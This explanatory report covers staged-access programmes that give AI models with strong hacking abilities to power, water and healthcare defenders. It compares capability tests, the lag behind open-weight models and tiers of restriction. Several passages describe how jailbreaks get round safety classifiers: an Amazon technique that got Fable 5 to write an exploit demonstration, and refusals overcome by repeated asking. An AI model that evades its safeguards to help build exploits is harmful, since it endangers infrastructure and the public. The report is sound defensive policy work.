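# Staged access to powerful AI for power, water and healthcare organisations

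## What staged access is and which programmes exist

Staged access means releasing an AI capability first to a few vetted users, and then to more as safeguards or defences improve. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released their models with the strongest hacking abilities this way. Each company runs an access programme, which gives selected organisations a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public cannot use. The early members were mostly technology and security companies. From June the programmes expanded further into critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would endanger public safety, health or the economy. They took in power companies, water utilities, healthcare organisations and their suppliers. The hope is that these organisations can repair their software before attackers have equally strong tools.

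### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker could use. An exploit is the working code or method that turns the flaw into an intrusion or damage, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement that launched Anthropic's programme, gives an example from OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other infrastructure and has a reputation for being hard to break into. Claude Mythos Preview, the model at the centre of the programme, found a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD's code that let anyone who could connect to a machine running the system crash it remotely. The mistake is the vulnerability, and whatever an attacker sends to cause the crash is the exploit. OpenBSD's maintainers have since issued a patch, but it protects only the machines whose owners install it. The patch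 also reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the new code with the old.

Flaws last that long because finding them used to take expertise that few people have. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video component used in many other programs. Automated testing tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several vulnerabilities to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported that the model did nearly all of this work without human steering.

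A model like that is dual use, meaning that the same capability serves attack and defence. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced the company's own access programme, gives a simple example. The request "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a programmer who means to patch them or from someone who means to break in. Even writing an exploit can have an innocent purpose. Security teams do it during triage (checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real and ranking them by urgency), since a flaw that nobody can exploit can wait. So a developer that judges requests by their content alone will either obstruct defenders or help attackers, and probably some of both. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most cyber work. The blocking is done by safety classifiers, smaller AI systems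 that detect risky requests or outputs. An access programme relaxes the blocking for people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

Operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines, is harder to patch than an office laptop, which can download an update overnight and restart. A controller may stay in service for twenty years, long after its maker has moved on to newer products. Restarting it can mean stopping the pump it controls, and a bad patch at a treatment plant could interrupt a town's water. The operator (the organisation that runs the service, such as a water utility or a hospital) therefore waits for a planned shutdown, and often for the maker's assurance that the patch is safe.

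Some OT weaknesses come from design rather than coding mistakes. Modbus, a 1979 communication protocol still common in industrial equipment, originally had no passwords, and a controller will carry out any properly formed command from any machine that can reach it. Finding bugs doesn't fix this, so the operator has to keep strangers off the network. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had enlisted 11 firms for OT security. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) covered the same launch and quoted a description of OT systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

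### The case for a head start

The argument for staged access begins with a forecast. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it expected many other AI developers to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and that some could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had written in February that cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control.

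If the forecast is right, permanently withholding one company's model protects people only until somebody else releases an equivalent. Releasing it to everyone at once favours attackers, who can use a new exploit the same day, while defenders still have to check the finding, then write, test and install a patch. Giving defenders the model first lets them fix flaws before attackers get it or an equivalent, and a fixed flaw can't be exploited with any model. OpenAI calls this head start a "defender's window". Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, calls it an "adaptation window" in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Policy researchers tend to speak of differential access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt use that term in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* for shaping who can use cyber-capable models so that defenders gain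 an advantage.

In principle, a developer could avoid staged access by releasing the model to everyone with safeguards that stop only attackers. Anthropic said in June that it did not have safeguards that good and knew of no other developer that did. A week later it made a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, generally available but blocked dual-use cyber work for all users, so defenders still need another way to get access to those capabilities.

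The value of the head start depends on how many repairs defenders finish while it lasts. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, ties the benefit to rapid prioritisation and an effective process for fixing things, as well as trusted access. By June, Anthropic was also describing verification, disclosure and patching as the bottleneck, and in October, six months into its programme, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". That admission deserves more weight than the companies' warnings about a coming wave of attacks, which may be correct but come from companies that also sell the remedy. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, who write from outside the companies, favour the approach but consider the company programmes limited in scope and want the US government to lead. Time is also short, since Anthropic's estimate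 of 6 to 12 months from 2 June gives a date between early December 2026 and June 2027.

### The programmes in date order

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced the most money so far, but it came seven months after the first programme and builds on two earlier ones.

| Programme and start (2026) | Model | Who may join | What comes with it | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
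| Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI, 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex, later GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5 | Verified security professionals and teams | $10 million in credits | None given at launch |
| Project Glasswing, Anthropic, 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | Organisations that build or maintain critical software | Up to $100 million in credits; $4 million in donations to open-source bodies | Anthropic: roughly 50 initial partners |
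| Daybreak, OpenAI, 11 May | GPT-5.5 at first; since August mainline models (Blue) and specialised cyber models (Red) | Verified public and private defenders | Code-security tools, partner services | OpenAI: 2,000 organisations and workspaces |
| Glasswing expansion, 2 June | As for Glasswing | Adds power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, in over 15 countries | Model access; scanning tools on request | Anthropic: about 150 more |
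| Fairwind Program, Google, 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Governments, infrastructure operators, core technology platforms | CodeMender, a tool that writes and checks patches | Flynn: over 650 partners |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, OpenAI, 3 September | Daybreak models | Essential services with small security budgets | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support | None given at launch |
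| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, Anthropic, 8 October | Claude models | Firms that defend OT | On-site engineers, threat research | Kovacs: 11 firms |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's counts are hard to compare because Anthropic counts organisations, while OpenAI adds organisations and workspaces together, and one company may well have several workspaces. Neither count measures how much those admitted use the model.

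In OpenAI's February pilot, users could verify themselves to do riskier security work with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and teams that needed something more permissive could ask for an invitation. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. As the scheme grew, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber and gave two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, access to evaluate it.

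Glasswing began by giving more concentrated help to fewer organisations. Anthropic named 11 launch partners besides itself, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The reasoning is that a patch to Linux or Windows protects everyone who relies on it, including hospitals. Most of the money came as credits, whose real value depends on Anthropic's own prices. Once the credits ran out, those prices were $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word). Anthropic gave much less in cash, with $2.5 million going to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

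Daybreak followed on 11 May. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* presents it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. Daybreak made Trusted Access for Cyber part of a broader offer: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards for general security work, a version for verified defenders, OpenAI's code-security product, and a network of security companies including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Companies could also ask OpenAI for a vulnerability scan.

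### Infrastructure joins in June

Glasswing had few partners from power, water or healthcare until Anthropic expanded it on 2 June. Many of the 150 or so new partners were suppliers, the companies and nonprofits that make the software or equipment operators depend on. Including suppliers makes sense because a water utility seldom writes the code in its controllers and could not patch it even with a complete list of its flaws. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a single hospital or town waterworks would almost never affect that many, so ordinary operators would benefit from Glasswing mostly indirectly, through patches from their suppliers.

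Little is publicly known about which infrastructure organisations have access. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new participants, and puts the total number of participants at about 200. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access. Demand far exceeded supply, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

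On 9 June, the vetted partners moved to a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). A US government export-control directive covering both models then led to the suspension of the partners' access to Mythos 5, which Cyber Security News dates to 12 June. By August, Mythos 5 was available again, in more places than before.

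### Results without the model

In August both companies began to offer defenders a restricted model's findings without the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is highest when a user can type instructions straight to the model, because a malicious user can keep steering it towards something harmful. The risk is much lower if the user sees only a finished product, such as a suggested patch or a security alert. From 21 August, customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan code they own through a product called Claude Security. The scan returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic added a $35 million fund, again in credits, for organisations that help secure open-source software.

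OpenAI had made a similar move on 10 August. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) listed 16 security and consulting firms, including Accenture, IBM, PwC, Fortinet and Cloudflare, that could build its restricted models into their own products and services. Only the approved firm has access to the models, and it uses them to do work for its customers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported that OpenAI introduced a split between Blue and Red at the same time, with Red for closely governed jobs such as penetration testing (a simulated attack that the owner has authorised).

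For a hospital or a small utility, getting access through a security company is probably more realistic than getting it directly from the developer. It may already pay such a company to watch its network, and it is unlikely to have staff who could run a specialised AI model. The drawback is that it then relies on the security company, which relies on the developer.

### Google and Microsoft

On 21 July Google announced a limited pilot of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners only. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no price, selection criteria or date for general release. Six weeks later Google followed with the Fairwind Program, which has a newer model and over 650 partners. Flynn lists healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance as the priority infrastructure sectors.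 Members use the model inside CodeMender, so they do not have to build their own scanning tools, and the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* forbid them to share or resell access. Google's charitable arm has also put $36 million into 35 cyber clinics, which give free hands-on help to more than 1,250 US hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities. The clinics are not an access programme, but small operators could use them more readily than Fairwind.

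Microsoft is mainly a participant in staged access, as a member of both Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber. Its *From capability to responsibility* (2026) defends phased release as a necessary complement to safety testing. In July, Microsoft also introduced its own cyber model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) calls the first security model Microsoft has trained in-house. Customers get it inside MDASH, a code-scanning product, and Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* describes controls such as audit records and isolated environments with no internet access. Microsoft thus restricts the setting in which the model runs, whereas Glasswing and Fairwind also restrict membership.

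### The billion dollars, and what came after

OpenAI's $1 billion September commitment is for defenders without the budgets of large companies: water and wastewater systems, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. OpenAI wants them to use it up within six months, by early March 2027. It describes the sum in one place as subsidised access and in another as access plus training, technical support and partnerships, without saying how much goes to each. The breakdown matters because unused credits cost OpenAI nothing and an under-staffed utility may struggle to use them.

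The announcement does include some help from people, through a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) that will train a first group of public-sector and water defenders and help them check findings and coordinate repairs. Organisations in a sector use an ISAC to exchange threat information and help, and MS-ISAC serves thousands of US public bodies, including utilities and public hospitals. OpenAI had already offered states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and assistance after attacks on US water systems, and said that teams had used this support to develop patches and confirm fixes while the water kept running. It also convened utility companies from 40 states and the District of Columbia. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* warns that more services and training leave decades-old security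 problems in place, and that many of these organisations need more workers who understand the physical systems they are protecting.

The programmes kept growing through the autumn. On 23 September OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine for defending civilian infrastructure, including hospital systems and the energy sector, which have been targets of cyberattacks there. On 6 October Anthropic added Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less powerful models. Glasswing's members are moving into the programme's most restricted tier. The current terms, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, cover Mythos 5.2 and direct most infrastructure operators to the most widely available tier, so an operator no longer needs a place in Glasswing to use a Mythos model directly.

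Two days later, Anthropic launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program for the operational technology (OT) behind power, water and transport. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) describes the programme as going beyond giving defenders a model. Anthropic sends engineers on site and contributes research on attackers. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) explains that it combines these with the expertise of cybersecurity companies. The 11 firms involved include CrowdStrike, Hitachi and PwC.

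For comparison, one scheme helps utilities without offering a restricted model. In October the consultancy Accenture, the OT security firm Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, set up a $10 million foundation for up to 500 small US utilities, or about $20,000 each if all the places fill. Greig (2026) reports in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* that it is open to water, wastewater, electric and gas utilities with under $100 million in annual revenue, which the founders say is 97% of them. The money pays for software that identifies the devices on a utility's network and suggests ways to deal with their vulnerabilities, for Accenture's help installing it, and for staff training.

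## How tightly to restrict a model, and when to widen access

A developer with a new model has to decide who outside the company may use it, and how long everyone else must wait. The decision depends partly on what the model can do and partly on what attackers can already do without it. Restricting a model that is good at hacking achieves little if anyone can download an open-weight model that is just as good. So the developer first measures what the model can do, then compares it with open-weight models, and then chooses a restriction and the conditions for relaxing it.

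### What the newest models can do

The most useful public tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Some are narrow tests in which the model must break into a single system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Others are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model must link dozens of steps across many machines. Ranges are the better guide to real attacks, which also usually take many steps.

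The Last Ones, one of these ranges, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over fully, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025.

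For power and water companies, the more relevant range is Cooling Tower, which focuses on OT. Mythos Preview failed it at first, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was not evidence that it couldn't attack industrial controllers. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had completed Cooling Tower. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, identifies the stronger checkpoint as the one that Glasswing partners received. AISI's first results therefore understated the capabilities of the model those partners had. A developer can underestimate its model in the same way if it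 bases its restrictions on tests of an early version.

Both ranges were easier targets than a well-run network because they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but a small water utility's network may well fit that description.

AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what a fully trusted user or a thief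 could do with the models. An ordinary customer could do much less.

Tests quickly become too easy at this pace. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt, so AISI could no longer measure the limit of its ability. If a developer relies on a test that has become too easy, several models will get near-perfect scores and the developer won't be able to tell which one needs tighter control.

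Epoch AI's review found much clearer progress in exploiting flaws than in finding them, which is a separate skill. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

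The evidence on finding flaws is messier. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded vulnerabilities of high or critical severity were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This rise may not be due to Mythos Preview's abilities alone, because Anthropic had also handed out up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spent on them. Epoch AI also looked at curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and ranking its findings better, which saves people time.

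If older models already find flaws well, a developer should restrict the ability to build exploits. Anthropic's researchers gave this ability as a main reason for launching Glasswing instead of releasing the model generally. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those into a complete attack.

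### What attackers already have

Open-weight models are the natural comparison, because anyone can run them privately and remove their safeguards. The usual measure is the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well.

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the spread. On 70 narrow tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network known as a cyber range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the range comparison less weight because it has few ranges. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the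 testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after the testers asked a few more times. A full-length range run cost about $85 with either of the Opus models tested and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

Epoch AI estimated in October, from its index of cyber benchmarks, that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, just below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. The best closed models had meanwhile reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

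Then in November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones, though neither could finish AISI's hardest range. One of the new ranges, Doing Life, is a small company network hardened to baseline guidance, with live antivirus on every machine. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi succeeded there in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, which is too few attempts to show which model is better. Kimi did not refuse any requests. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts Kimi's cost at about $42 per successful run.

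Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, so the lag in this case was about five months. Keeping Mythos 5 from the public now does little to stop someone who wants to use an AI to move through a company network.

The best open model may be five months behind at moving through a network but further behind at writing new exploits. NIST, the US standards agency, tested the earlier Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 real flaws in a browser component. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like on the target. The most cyber-capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Moonshot then deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The gap in exploit-writing therefore depends partly on a choice that the next company may not make, and someone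 with the weights could try to train the ability back in.

### Three levels of restriction

Research on differential access describes three levels of restriction along a continuum. A developer can apply different levels to different users of the same model.

| Level | When it suits | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Modest capabilities, or ones that open-weight models already match | Most defenders benefit, and outsiders can build new tools | Little oversight; criminals get the same tools |
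| Manage access | Medium and higher risk | Reaches many defenders while keeping riskier functions for those who can handle them | Vetting is slow and complex, and can favour rich organisations |
| Deny by default | Abilities that would give small groups the offensive power of a state | Fewest opportunities for misuse or theft | Most defenders go without |

Beyond publishing a model, a developer can promote access by paying for defenders to use it, teaching them to use it, or working through companies that already serve them. This makes sense for flaw-finding tools that are no better than what attackers can download, since a small hospital gains nothing if its supplier waits for permission to use an equivalent tool.

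Managed access usually works in tiers. In one illustrative scheme, major makers of operating systems and security products get almost all of the model's capabilities. Smaller security firms and independent researchers can use it to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but can't get a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets the model with safeguards on dual-use work. The developer reviews the tiers as models improve and defenders repair their systems.

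Under denial by default, only a few defenders get access to the model, under strict supervision. The developer or a government can still help others by running the model for them, for example to attack their systems with permission and report the weaknesses. In the extreme version, only the developer and governments have the model. The main danger is what researchers call an offensive overhang, where an attacker steals the model or builds an equivalent and defenders are unprepared because they have never worked with one. The organisations left out also tend to be water utilities and healthcare providers, which attackers already target and which struggle to afford even basic security tools.

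To choose between the levels, a developer can rate a model's skill in each area on a scale of none, beginner, expert and well-resourced state. It should base the restrictions on the highest rating. For example, a model that exploits flaws as well as a state hacking unit needs the restrictions for that level, even if it is mediocre at hiding its tracks, because an attacker will use it to exploit flaws.

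Glasswing was close to denial by default in April, when roughly 50 organisations had access and there was no public version. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes it as a differential access programme for a few major technology companies. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber was managed access from the start. Anthropic moved towards managed access with the June expansion, and again in October when it added Mythos to the tiers of its Cyber Verification Program.

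### One model in two forms

Safeguards let a developer limit what users can get from a model without training a weaker one. Anthropic did this in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 has fewer.

Safety classifiers are the safeguard that does most to separate them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous dual-use ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless but look a little like cyber work. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It knew this would annoy programmers with good reasons for asking, but accepted that so it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

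The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak may only unlock requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a single dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June, though it thinks full immunity is probably impossible.

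An early breach shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge the severity of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Their report led to the June suspension of both models. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. The jailbreak had bypassed the classifiers without giving anyone a new ability. Comparing against other models is the right test, although Anthropic is judging its own product. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. A new classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

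Anthropic has kept the two names for its latest models. Fable 5.2 is public, and Mythos 5.2 is for vetted users, who no longer need a place in Glasswing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The AISI results above don't cover Mythos 5.2, and Fable 5.2's score doesn't measure hacking skill, so neither shows how much more cyber ability a vetted user gets.

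### A small cohort or broad access

People who accept that Mythos-class models need some restriction still disagree about how many organisations to admit. The main arguments for a small cohort are that it lowers the risk of theft and is easier to supervise. Each new member adds accounts that a hacker could steal, and state hackers will target the members with the best access. A developer can watch fifty organisations far more closely than five thousand. With a small cohort, it can also favour big suppliers, whose patches reach the most people.

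The reply is that suppliers see only part of the problem. They can fix flaws in their own products, but they don't know that a particular hospital left an old server connected to the internet, or how a water utility joined its office network to its pumps. Those local weaknesses stay in place until someone with access to the local network looks for them. A small cohort also leaves one company deciding which hospitals and utilities matter, and the organisations with the least capacity are the easiest to leave out. (How a developer might choose better is the next section's subject.)

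Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, made a more sweeping objection in June. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had just warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren took them to believe that these abilities could no longer be confined to well-meaning users, and he agreed. He was early, since AISI measured a lag of at least four months in July, and defenders can do a lot in that time. But he was right that restriction can't hold for long on any one model, as Kimi K3.1 Pro has since shown for Mythos 5.

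Broad access can also help defenders find more flaws, because the search divides easily among many people. A thousand defenders who each check their own systems will cover ground that fifty can't. OpenAI has tried something close to this with GPT-5.5, which AISI found slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a full attack but the best model in the world on individual cyber tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* pointed out in the spring that OpenAI nevertheless released the model to the public, with safeguards, while Anthropic kept Mythos unreleased. No catastrophe followed. In early October, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, linked to Epoch AI data that showed cyber incidents flat since Fable 5's release.

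Those quiet months are weak evidence. Both public models ran behind safeguards, so the record supports classifiers more than it supports releasing unrestricted models. Attackers may also need time to learn a new tool. Later in October, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October" led Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, to ask whether he had underestimated them. Yet in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) also thought that the strain on responders looked like "the system working". A successful programme for defenders would also produce a surge of disclosures, so the surge doesn't settle the argument.

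It is probably better to set access separately for each ability than to choose one number of users for the whole model. A large verified group can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code, because attackers have tools that find flaws nearly as well. A smaller group should be able to use it to write working exploits, at least while open-weight models are worse at this. OpenAI's split between Blue and Red models and Anthropic's tiers both roughly follow this approach.

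### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

The strictest form of denial by default, in which a developer keeps its strongest model to itself, addresses a different worry from the one behind Glasswing. Vetting customers guards against malicious ones, but not against a model that takes harmful actions on its own, which a careful water utility is no better placed to contain than the lab that built it. An internal-only policy may therefore be right for a model nobody can control, but it leaves infrastructure defenders with no head start if competitors reach the same ability a few months later and release it. The developer could reduce that problem by running the model itself, in isolation, on code that suppliers send in, and returning only the findings, though it would still have to control the model in its own buildings.

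### When the head start runs out

A head start is long enough if an organisation can install fixes before attackers have an equivalent model. The lag before attackers have one must therefore be longer than the total time the organisation spends waiting for the programme to open to it, getting admitted, finding flaws, and writing and installing fixes.

Three imaginary organisations each need one month to find flaws and another to write and test the fixes (or get them from a supplier). These durations are assumptions for illustration, and real ones vary a great deal.

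- A large software company is a member on launch day and installs fixes through automatic updates within a month. It needs 3 months.
- An equipment supplier has to wait 2 months for the programme to open to it, roughly the time between Glasswing's launch and its June expansion. Admission takes another month, and its customers install the fixes within a month. It needs 6 months.
- A power company joins at the same time as the supplier, but can install fixes in its control equipment only at a planned shutdown 6 months later. It needs 11 months.

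The table shows how much time is left after subtracting these totals from four possible lags: the low end of AISI's July range, the five months between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the low and high ends of Epoch AI's October estimate.

| Organisation | Months needed | Lag of 4 | Lag of 5 | Lag of 6 | Lag of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 3 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Equipment supplier | 6 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
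| Power company | 11 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 |

The supplier has no head start if the lag is exactly six months, so within Epoch AI's range a few weeks of paperwork determine whether it finishes in time. Faster admission would not be enough for the power company, which would need 8 months even with access on launch day, one month more than the longest lag in the table. The company has to install fixes sooner or protect the equipment another way, such as by cutting it off from other networks.

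An organisation that is already a member doesn't have to wait or apply again for the next model. The supplier therefore needs only 3 months in its second round and finishes 2 months before a five-month lag ends. This is a good reason to admit organisations early, even ones that will make little use of the first model.

Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw it repairs, even if they don't have a model that could find the flaw unaided. The example overlooks this, so it is too optimistic about defenders' safety. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with Firefox, whose developers publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. For the power company, the danger could therefore begin in month 5, when the supplier publishes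 its fix, and last until the shutdown in month 11. Industrial equipment makers usually keep their source code private, which should make it harder, but not impossible, to turn their fixes into exploits.

### Conditions for widening access

A developer can decide in advance what would justify widening access. One condition is that an open-weight model has caught up, as Kimi K3.1 Pro has with Mythos 5 in working through networks. By that test, Anthropic should already be loosening its restrictions on that ability, but should keep those on exploit-building until somebody has compared the two models on that skill too.

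Another condition for widening access is better safeguards, which allowed Fable 5's release long before any open model matched it. The right evidence for them is that outside testers have made a serious effort to find a universal jailbreak and failed. A third condition is that repairs are keeping up with discoveries. If current members have thousands of confirmed flaws waiting for a fix, more users searching the same software will mostly add to the backlog. In that case, it makes more sense to admit people who can write and install patches, or who look after systems that nobody has checked.

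A staged-access scheme should also set conditions for tightening access. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale of jailbreak severity that would suit this purpose. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find out about it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A prompt circulating online that got the model to build exploits on the first try would score high on all four, and would justify withdrawing access within hours.

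A developer must widen access well before an open-weight model catches up, because otherwise new members will only be starting their repairs when attackers get the tools. The supplier in the example needs four months from the day the programme opens to it. With a lag of six months, the developer must therefore admit the supplier by month 2, which is about when Anthropic expanded Glasswing. With the five-month lag between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the deadline is month 1.

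## Choosing which organisations get access

When Project Glasswing grew to about 200 members in June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. No developer can vet that many applicants at once, so it has to decide which to admit first. It could start with the organisations that most people depend on or with those best able to use the model, but these are often different. For example, a whole town may depend on a water utility that has no security specialists.

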